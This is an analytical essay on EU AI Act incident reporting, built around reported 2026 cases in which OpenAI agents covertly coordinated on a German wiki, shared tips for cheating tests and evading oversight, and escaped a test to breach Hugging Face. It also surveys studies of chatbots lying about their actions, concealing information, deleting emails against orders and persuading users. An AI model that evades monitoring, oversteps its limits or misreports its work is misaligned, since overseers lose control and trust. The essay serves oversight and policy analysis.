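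The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If OpenAI received the Amsterdam user's message on 1 December but concluded only on 8 December that ChatGPT was involved, it could argue that the report was due on 23 December rather than 16 December. The user would answer that they had blamed ChatGPT in the message, so OpenAI was aware as soon as somebody read it. The Code does not specify how long a company may leave a message unread, so a company with a slow support desk may get more time.

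The initial report must contain seven items, to the best of the company's knowledge:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the material that shows the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or intends to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The company can later add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs and any failed safeguards. It can also later add any connected pattern from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The Amsterdam case could so bring earlier false promises to the AI Office's attention, even if those had harmed nobody. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved when the company has taken steps to put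 the harm right, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), its fields match the information that the Code requires. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) summarises the Commission's aim as making reporting consistent and transparent. act legal would have expected a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This seems a fair criticism, because a company may have to file the form several times for the same incident.

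A more important gap for users is that none of the nine required items covers how the company learned of the incident or when someone first told it. Without this, the AI Office cannot tell whether the company acted on the first report or only after many, or how often users' reports lead to anything. Adding one question to the template would fix this.

Signatories may also include later, similar incidents in the report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period. This saves work when the same failure recurs. But the Amsterdam user's experience may then appear only as an addition to someone else's case, and the Code does not require the company to attach what either person wrote.

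### The separate duty for high-risk systems

The reporting duty in Article 73 depends on whether a system is meant for a high-risk use, unlike the duty in Article 55(1)(c), which depends on the model. The National Law Review's examples of high-risk uses include employment, education and credit assessment. An ordinary conversation with ChatGPT about chest pains would not normally fall under Article 73.

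Both duties can apply to the same incident. If a company sells a high-risk recruitment system built on another company's model, it may have to report under Article 73, and the model's provider under Article 55(1)(c). The system's provider normally reports to a national market surveillance authority. Since the July amendment, it must report to the AI Office if the Office supervises the system, and the Office then informs the authority in the country where that provider or its representative is based.

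Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73*, an online edition of the law. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, which postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 73. The classification rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

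Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* (2026) nevertheless treats the reporting duty as having applied to some of the product-related systems since August 2026. The better reading is probably that a provider cannot have a high-risk system before the classification rules apply, so Article 73 will have little practical effect until December 2027. Even then, most systems already on the market will stay outside the rules unless their makers significantly change the design. None of these postponements affects Article 55(1)(c).

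The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a separate template for high-risk systems in September 2025, and took comments until 7 November. The guidance still appears to be a draft. Further guidance, on how providers of high-risk systems should plan their monitoring, is not due until September 2027. The Article 73 draft does not cover Article 55(1)(c), so adopting it would not settle whether OpenAI has to report the Amsterdam user's two nights in hospital.

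## The German wiki incident of 2026, which outsiders noticed first

In May and June 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI posted thousands of messages on DseWiki, a nearly inactive German wiki for software developers. A moderator noticed the posts three months before OpenAI acknowledged them. At first the moderator had no reason to think an AI company was responsible. Even after there were signs that one was, the AI Act offered no suitable way to report what was happening.

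### What the moderator could have reported

Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) dates the agents' first test edits to 11 May and their first lists of links on DseWiki to 24 May. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A moderator noticed the links on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam.

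Spam was the natural explanation for the posts, because old wikis that anyone can edit attract a lot of it. The moderator could have complained to the operator of the network the posts came from. But a complaint under the AI Act must describe an infringement, and on 2 June the moderator could hardly have known that an AI system was involved.

The evidence improved two weeks later, when the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They were working on a timed test and left each other answers and tips for cheating and avoiding human oversight. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. On 19 June, while a moderator was deleting pages, agents posted a warning about the deletions and began making backup copies. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart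 from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

By then the moderator could have suspected OpenAI but could not have been sure, because anyone, including a spammer or prankster, can register an account with "OpenAI" in its name. The messages were better evidence, but only OpenAI could compare them with its logs.

The most useful step would therefore have been to write to OpenAI. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, the company has promised to facilitate incident reports from third parties, including people who have never used its products, though it would not have had to reply.

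The formal routes to an authority fitted the case badly. The moderator was neither a downstream provider nor professionally connected to OpenAI, which ruled out the downstream channel and probably the whistleblower tool. Article 85 allows anyone to complain about an infringement, but it is hard to say which provision was infringed. Article 5's ban on manipulation protects people's decisions, but the agents were writing to each other. It would be more natural to accuse OpenAI of failing to control its model or to report what the model did, but that concerns Article 55, which the public complaints tool excludes. The remaining option was an ordinary letter to the AI Office or to a member of the newly appointed scientific panel.

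OpenAI's staff had better evidence than outsiders and a better way to report it. According to Reuters, whose story Nolan and Willison summarise, company officials knew of the incident for weeks and kept it quiet, and some employees wanted a wider investigation. An employee could have told the AI Office anonymously through the whistleblower tool, but no such report has become public.

### What the researchers could have reported

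After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, four researchers from a group called the Nightingale collective (Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen) searched the web for traces of other agents. They asked an AI model for kinds of websites that agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included old wikis. They rebuilt DseWiki's deleted pages from the edit history, then published a report and their data on 4 September.

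The published counts differ. The technology site tbreak reports that the researchers found roughly 18,000 posts in total and that Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE puts the figure at about 17,000. All of these are far above the roughly two edits a year the site had been getting.

The researchers could identify the company with much more confidence than the moderator could. They had the full set of messages and found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site. They inferred that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. The timing is good circumstantial evidence for this, but a record of visits cannot show what the visitors knew or decided.

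Even with better evidence, the researchers had no formal way to complain about a breach of Article 55, just like the NGO that has tested a model for months.

Publication was also fast. Reuters ran its story the same day, OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and the Commission commented on 7 September.

That speed depended on a famous company, thousands of posts and a news agency with sources inside OpenAI. By 9 September outsiders had found at least 12 more affected sites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. Those edits alone would hardly have interested a journalist, and the teacher would have had little reason to connect them with OpenAI until someone found the same pattern elsewhere.

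### What OpenAI and the Commission have confirmed

OpenAI's statement of 5 September confirmed that its agents were involved, but little else. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* notes that the company did not explain what it had known about the agents' behaviour or why it had waited.

| Claim | Evidence from others | OpenAI's position in early September |
| --- | --- | --- |
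| OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board | Account names and the content of the messages | Confirmed |
| They posted between 15,000 and 18,000 times | The wiki's edit history | No figure in its statement |
| Staff probably discovered the agents in June | Visits linked to OpenAI before the activity stopped | Did not say when it learned of them |
| Legal advisers resisted a wider investigation | People who spoke to Reuters | Denied that its legal team discouraged investigation |

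The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* concludes that no monitoring, including OpenAI's own, had caught the incident. If the researchers are right about the visits in June, that conclusion is too strong, because OpenAI would have found the agents within weeks. The failure would then be that it told nobody outside the company.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever formally reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. The Next Web and Nolan took this to mean a report about the wiki. But on 18 September Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's words, as quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new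 incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), do not specify the incident, so he may have meant the company's report on Hugging Face.

The law requires reports "without undue delay", so if a report on the wiki exists, its date matters. A report from June would mean that the system had worked out of public view. One sent after 4 September would have given the AI Office information that was already in the news.

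### Hugging Face and RubyGems

The Hugging Face breach unfolded differently because the victim could investigate it. Agents entered the company's servers on 9 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face made the breach public on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI said only on 21 July that the agents were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how they had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken in to get the answers. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for a living, could tell that an AI agent had attacked it before the public learned whose agent it was. The moderator of a small wiki would be much less likely to work that out.

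The RubyGems incident, like the wiki incident, came to light through outsiders. On 11 September independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempt. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

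| Incident | First public account | OpenAI's acknowledgement | Formal report to the AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DseWiki, May to July | Researchers and Reuters, 4 September | 5 September | Accounts conflict |
| Hugging Face, July | The victim, 16 July | 21 July | Yes |
| RubyGems, May | Researchers, 11 September | By 18 September, in part | None by 18 September |

### Did OpenAI have to report these incidents?

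Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the AI Act required the missing RubyGems report. Euractiv is more cautious and notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The dispute is over whether there was enough harm and whether the duty to report covers a model that the company has not released.

The case against a duty to report the wiki incident starts from the four harms in Article 3(49), which *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) reviews. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account points to a breach of fundamental rights law. Filling a dormant wiki with messages between agents also falls far short of serious harm to property.

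The case for a duty would probably have to rest on harm to property. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classifies the takeover as such harm. But the entry is AI-generated, gives the wrong year for the events, and does not address whether the harm was serious. The agents mostly added pages to a site that anyone may edit. Hennis seems to be right on this point.

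The Hugging Face breach is harder to dismiss because the agents broke into another company's systems. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report it, although similar incidents in the future may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta (2026) are less sure in *AI Goes Off Script*, because the breach arguably caused none of the four harms. They note that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance.

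The Code of Practice does not settle this either. Its time limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches suggests that its drafters expected companies to report them. But the Act's definition prevails, so OpenAI could argue that a breach without one of the four harms needs no report. The Commission could answer that the time limit would then rarely apply. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach, but according to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

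The second part of the dispute concerns models in testing. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that an internal research model it never released was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Article 55 binds only providers, and a company becomes one by placing a model on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before that point from the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

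The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties of providers of advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The recital's reference to incidents caused by a model's development supports this view. Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Commission could argue covers agents operating on other people's websites.

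The Commission's reading is fairly convincing for a test version of a model that the company later sells, but much weaker for a research model that never reaches the market, because such a model may have no "provider" as the Act uses the term. Arnold and Llerena write that the agents in the Hugging Face case ran on GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the unreleased model, so OpenAI could not rely entirely on the unreleased model's status. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission had publicly addressed the question for the wiki incident when The Next Web published its article in September.

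A harm threshold is poorly suited to incidents like these. Loss of control is a systemic risk under the Code, and agents that share tips for avoiding oversight are evidence of it whether or not they damage anything. Arnold and Llerena find the same problem in US state laws, where most categories of reportable incident require actual harm. They object that authorities need a report to judge how dangerous an event was, so the law should not make reporting depend on that judgment.

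OpenAI may still have had to consider the wiki incident in its own risk assessment, as a near miss under the Code. Hennis also notes that the Code's examples of monitoring include watching public forums, which is roughly how the researchers found the agents. But none of this required OpenAI to tell the moderator or to send the AI Office a separate report.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model acted in ways its developers did not intend. It had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, for which companies have established procedures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment and promised a framework.

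On 16 September, OpenAI published what Euractiv describes as an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, and disclosed further cases of misalignment in the same post. Euractiv mentions no contact point for people whose websites the agents have used. Faster disclosure would have helped the researchers, who had to reconstruct what OpenAI could have told them, but not the moderator, who in June needed an address to write to and someone at OpenAI who could check whether the agents were the company's.

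Affected outsiders also need OpenAI to contact them, and it has done this badly even with a government. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

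## What users should be able to report: deception, persuasion and other systemic risks

Unlike the moderator of DseWiki, who could see that something odd was going on, someone whom a chatbot has deceived or persuaded may notice nothing unusual. A form built for accidents has fields for what happened, when, and who was harmed, and this person may be unable to fill in any of them.

A user who still believes a false statement has no reason to report it. The Pennsylvania user might never have written to the FTC if the chatbot had promised something they didn't check. Even a user who catches a falsehood can rarely tell from one conversation whether the model deceived them or made a mistake. Persuasion is even harder to notice, because people change their minds for many reasons. A chatbot's influence may be detectable only by comparing many people who talked to it with many who did not.

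A reporting channel can still use what these people know if it asks them what they observed and leaves intent and cause to investigators.

### Three kinds of deception

Deception can mean a false statement about the world, a false account of what the model has done, or concealment of something the user would want to know. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects apparent cases from users' public posts. The examples of false accounts and concealment in this table come from that collection.

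| Kind | Example | What the user can observe | What normally only the provider holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False statement | A chatbot says that two medicines are safe together when they are not | The statement, and a reliable source that contradicts it | How often other users get the same answer; what the company's tests found |
| False account of its own actions | A coding agent twice confirms that it has saved files, but it has not, and the data are lost | The claim and the missing files | The log of what the model did; whether it had any means of doing what it claimed |
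| Concealment | A chatbot uses stored information about a user's past work, then passes it off as a guess | Usually nothing, unless the reasoning on screen or a later contradiction gives it away | The full reasoning, the product's instructions and the data the model could reach |

A false statement is poor evidence of deception because models often make ordinary mistakes. It is stronger evidence if the model repeats the statement after the user corrects it, which a transcript can show.

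False accounts of the model's own actions suit user reports much better, because the user can often check them, for example by looking for a file the model claims to have saved. In one case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user for months that human teams were handling the user's suggested edits to an online encyclopedia, and it described review queues and gave ticket numbers. The teams, queues and tickets did not exist. Something very similar happened to Allan Brooks and the Pennsylvania user with another company's product. An authority would want to know how common this is, and a reporting form could include a question about whether the system claimed to have contacted a human.

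Neither a false account nor a later confession proves that a model meant to mislead anyone. One coding agent that had faked the results of a repair said it had done it "so you'd stop being angry". The faked results are the part worth reporting, since the explanation deserves as little weight as ChatGPT's remark to the Pennsylvania user about putting the brand first.

Users discover concealment mostly by luck. In the case of the stored information, the user could read the reasoning of Google's Gemini, which included a plan to hide where the information came from. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that such reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced the answer, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. If users had to prove concealment to file a report, almost nobody could. It would be more sensible to accept a reasoned suspicion with the conversation attached, since the company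 can check its logs.

Users have more evidence of what agents do, because agents act on users' files and accounts and leave traces there. In another case from the study, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. The user could show both the commands and the emptied inbox. This is loss of control on a small scale, and ordinary users are well placed to report it.

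Users are badly placed to report the Code's two other systemic risks. The victim of a cyberattack sees the damage but seldom learns which model the attacker used. Someone who gets usable instructions for a weapon from a chatbot probably either wanted them or lacks the expertise to know they would work.

### What public posts have revealed

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X, dated October 2025 to March 2026, that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence that an AI system had defied its user or developer, or hidden something. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

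To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Claude agreed with their joint verdict slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and the researchers had picked the posts to include clear examples.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which meant that the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the account somewhat doubtful. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, a volunteer turned down an agent's contribution to matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software, and the agent responded by publishing a blog post attacking the volunteer. The study was about covert behaviour, but its best-documented case was an open attempt to put pressure on a person.

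The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. Models may have been misbehaving more, but several new agents also came out during those months, and people may have become better at documenting what they saw. Nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations went well, so the study can't give a rate of misbehavior.

Later figures show that such counts are unsteady. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the same project logged more than 300 cases in July, almost twice the number for June. July was roughly at the level of the previous February and March, so the count must have fallen in between, unless the researchers changed their method.

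METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much stricter collection, with only 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR, a research group that tests AI models, scores each case separately for how far the agent exceeded its task and for what it did to avoid detection. It found elements of both in 25 cases. A reporting form could also separate the two, because a user may be certain that an agent deleted something but not know whether it tried to hide this.

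Posts on X also come from an unusual group of people. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their sample to contain too many coding agents and too few consumer chatbots, and they note that many professionals can't publish transcripts from work. Their method would also miss people like the Pennsylvania user, who wrote to a consumer agency instead of posting online. An official channel could reach such people and allow follow-up questions.

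### Persuasion that one person cannot see

The best evidence on persuasion comes from experiments that no individual user could reproduce. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

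On average, participants ended up about nine points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. With a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, the difference was almost 12 points. When the researchers combined the most persuasive methods they tested, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

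These are large effects for a nine-minute chat, but a participant who moved from 40 to 50 could not have known how much of the change was due to the model. They might have moved a few points just by thinking about the question. The researchers could measure the model's effect because they had a control group. A user at home can't make that comparison and normally can't see the chatbot's instructions.

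The experiments also suggest that some obvious questions for a form would be poor ones, such as whether the chatbot used personal information to win the user over or whether it made false claims. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, whereas telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. False claims were more common in the most persuasive set-ups, where about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, but telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. The models persuaded people mainly by making a large number of claims, most of them accurate, which to a user looks much like a thorough answer.

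Newer models can be more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters could choose the topics and had paid time to prepare, but the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further. In a separate test, the AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity. Their lead over the debaters, who had since been coached, disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human.

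In both studies, people agreed to take part in a conversation, and the researchers chose its purpose. It is unclear how many people would put up with a long political argument from a chatbot in daily life, but the results show that an absence of complaints would be weak evidence that a system isn't persuading people. User reports are more useful when they describe the conduct around the persuasion, such as a hidden sponsor, an invented identity, or a chatbot that keeps returning to a subject the user has tried to drop.

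### The Reddit experiment

People complained about a covert persuasion experiment on r/changemyview after it had ended. Members of this Reddit forum invite others to challenge their opinions. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the experiment between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 AI-written comments and a forum membership of 3.8 million.

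The comments appeared under invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (404 Media, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). The moderators did not know about the experiment until the researchers told them. The moderators then filed an ethics complaint with the university (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

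Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes the researchers' initial defence that they had checked every comment for harm and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They later apologised to the forum's members. But according to the moderators' post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the team had switched from the arguments its ethics commission approved to personalised ones without asking the commission again, which weakens that defence considerably.

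The moderators' complaint was strong because it concerned conduct: undisclosed bots, false identities and a missing ethics review. They did not need to show that any member had changed their mind. A channel that required each complainant to prove an effect would have excluded them, even though the experiment was meant to change people's minds.

The forum's members thought they were talking to people, and in this experiment they were also not customers of any AI company. They could not have answered a form that begins by asking which AI product they were using. The form should accept reports from people who encountered an AI system without choosing to and from moderators acting on behalf of a community, including reports of events that came to light months later. The AI Office would then have to find out which model was involved and whether the problem lay with the model or with the people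 running it.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Users were much quicker to notice a change to ChatGPT in April 2025. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI quietly updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in the third week of April. Complaints soon spread online. Some people merely found the new version annoying, while others showed it validating conspiracy theories or encouraging users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not recognised the problem before release, and had withdrawn the update by 29 April.

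A single flattering reply could pass for friendliness, and its recipient may well have enjoyed it. People recognised the pattern because many of them saw the same change at about the same time and posted examples that others could try. The Reddit members could not compare examples in this way because each comment looked like a different person's opinion.

Some of the GPT-4o posts were informal tests in which users tried to provoke the worst answer they could. These tests showed what the model would do when provoked, but they are little evidence of how often it gave such answers in ordinary use. A form should therefore ask whether the reporter was testing the system, but a report should not be rejected because it came from a test.

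Dai and colleagues point out that this flaw was unusually well suited to social media because it affected nearly everyone and the examples were funny or shocking. If a model gave subtly bad advice to people with a rare illness, few posts about it would become popular. Those people would need a way to report the problem without having to attract an audience.

### Three legal tests for the same conversation

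The law sorts these harms by tests that a user can't easily apply. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has four main elements:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- the aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
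- the decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Code's category of harmful manipulation covers models that could help to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. But an incident counts as serious only if it leads to one of the grave harms listed in Article 3(49).

Suppose the user in Amsterdam has epilepsy and is tired of taking tablets. ChatGPT praises their plan to stop and falsely claims to have cleared it with a pharmacist. The legal position depends heavily on what happens next.

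| What happens next | Article 5(1)(a) | Harmful manipulation in the Code | Serious incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user calls a real pharmacist and keeps taking the tablets | Probably not, because they took no harmful decision | Not on its own | No, a near miss |
| The user stops for three days and has no seizure | Possibly, because serious harm was likely | Not on its own | No, a near miss |
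| The user stops and a seizure puts them in hospital | Possibly | Not on its own | Probably |
| An update makes ChatGPT tell thousands of people the same thing, with no known injuries | Possibly, for those who acted on it | Possibly | No |

The word "purposefully" is again the main obstacle under Article 5(1)(a). OpenAI could argue that nobody designed ChatGPT to invent pharmacists. The user could answer that the word may apply only to "manipulative" techniques, not "deceptive" ones, and that the Act's recitals do not require intent to cause harm. Neither reading is obviously right. Evidence that OpenAI had seen the behaviour in testing and released the model anyway would greatly help the user, but OpenAI would hold that evidence.

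The Code's category is similarly hard to apply. A flattering model may mislead thousands of people without pursuing any aim, and whether that counts as *strategic* distortion is debatable. A single conversation could matter, though, if it misled a minister deciding whether to close a power station.

The user's transcript would be the same in all four versions. To choose the right legal category before reporting, the user would need to know whether other people had received the same advice and what OpenAI had intended. It makes more sense for the authority to choose the category.

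### Where to set the threshold

It is harder to decide whether a public channel should accept only reports of harm or also reports of near misses and flaws. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines how nine safety-critical industries in the United States handle this.

One reason to set a low threshold for reports is that serious harm is rare. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same proportions, but most of the harm that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found in the posts on X was limited or easy to undo, which suggests a similar pattern. A channel that accepted only reports of serious harm would miss nearly all of these incidents. It also couldn't accept a report about the imaginary pharmacist until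 someone had a seizure.

A strict harm threshold might exclude almost all reports of persuasion. If a chatbot shifts the views of a million voters by a few points each, no individual voter has suffered anything that would count as an injury on a reporting form.

The main argument for a high threshold is that a low one could bring in too many reports. Wei and Heim warn that reports can overwhelm a system, especially if most of them are complaints about the product. On X, fewer than one in 200 of the posts that passed the first screening contained reasonably good evidence. A dedicated form should bring in a higher share of useful reports, because people would fill it in deliberately and it could ask for details, but many of the reports the AI Office received would still not be useful.

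A high threshold is also more precise. Wei and Heim describe how American car makers exploited vague rules by denying that the faults under investigation were related to safety. In some US states, companies did not have to report the theft of encrypted data, and did not report it even when the thieves had also taken the key. An AI company could exploit a vague duty to report "deception" in the same way.

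That argument is convincing for companies, which may face penalties for what they report or fail to report, but weak for members of the public, who have no reporting duty to evade. Many of the industries in Wei and Heim's review require reports of severe harm and also accept voluntary reports of near misses. The EU could likewise keep a strict definition for providers and a lower threshold for everyone else.

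A low threshold still needs some limits, and these can differ by category:

- **False statements:** accept them if they concern health, safety, money or legal rights, or if the model repeats them after a correction. Otherwise the channel will fill up with ordinary errors.
- **False accounts of the model's own actions, and concealment:** accept them without any harm, because they bear directly on whether people can supervise these systems.
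- **Agents that exceed or ignore instructions:** accept them if the reporter can describe both the instruction and what the agent did.
- **Persuasion:** accept reports of hidden AI, invented identities, undisclosed sponsors or persistent pressure, without proof that anyone changed their mind.

Under these rules, the authority would have accepted a report in April 2025 that GPT-4o was encouraging people to stop taking their medication, even if nobody had yet done so. It would have rejected complaints that the new version was annoying, although some were early signs of the same flaw.

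## The report form, evidence and sorting of reports

A report that a chatbot told someone to stop their medication is of little use if nobody can find out which version gave the advice, when, or in response to what prompt. Few users know that these details matter, so the form has to include questions about them. It should require enough detail that staff don't spend their time on reports they cannot check, but not so much that people give up halfway.

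Existing report forms vary widely. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, most of them run by AI companies, security bodies or incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They then built their own system, FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), and presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

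### What is wrong with existing forms

Longpre and colleagues found five recurring problems:

- **Finding the channel.** Even many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, or which one fitted a given flaw.
- **Unclear scope.** Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its reward programme accepts reports of only three. Each organisation also sorts harms into its own categories.
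- **Missing details.** Most forms ask for the name of the model but have no separate fields for its version or how the person reached it.
- **Isolated recipients.** Companies rarely share reports with competitors, so someone who finds a flaw in five companies' models may have to fill in five forms.
- **Illegal material.** Possessing evidence of child sexual abuse can itself be a crime, but only one of the 12 forms gave guidance on this.

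Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms also differ greatly in length.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, security flaws | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic, security flaws | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
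| CERT Coordination Center (software flaws) | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS (attacks on AI systems) | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The number of fields is a crude measure of effort, since one box marked "describe what happened" can take longer to fill in than ten menus. The consultation included 14 academics and nine people from AI developers, but no group of ordinary chatbot users. Some of the academics could not tell whether the form was meant for such users.

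### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI's form has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the report and directs the user to the appropriate authorities.

The other two answers sort the report into one of four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker could use) and hazards. They also determine which questions appear later. If the Amsterdam user reports harm but no scope for misuse, they will not see the questions about attackers.

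In the second step, the user identifies the system and can give contact details. They can answer "unknown" if they are not sure which model it was. They then choose categories of harm before describing the event. These categories were originally at the end of the form, but the developers moved them forward after hearing in the consultation that they came too late to guide the reporter's first description. The form has separate severity ratings for the individual and for society, because flattery that hardly affects one person may be serious across millions of conversations. It also shows the company's policies for the chosen product so that the user can point to a possible violation.

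In the last step, the user can download the report as a JSON-LD file, which labels the model, the type of harm and other details so that software can extract them. The system suggests recipients based on those labels, and the user chooses among them. By default, the system does not store the report.

The opening questions can be hard to answer. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of something may not know whether it harmed them, and the Amsterdam user may not know whether a criminal could exploit false promises of a doctor. "Don't know" would be a sensible third answer to both questions.

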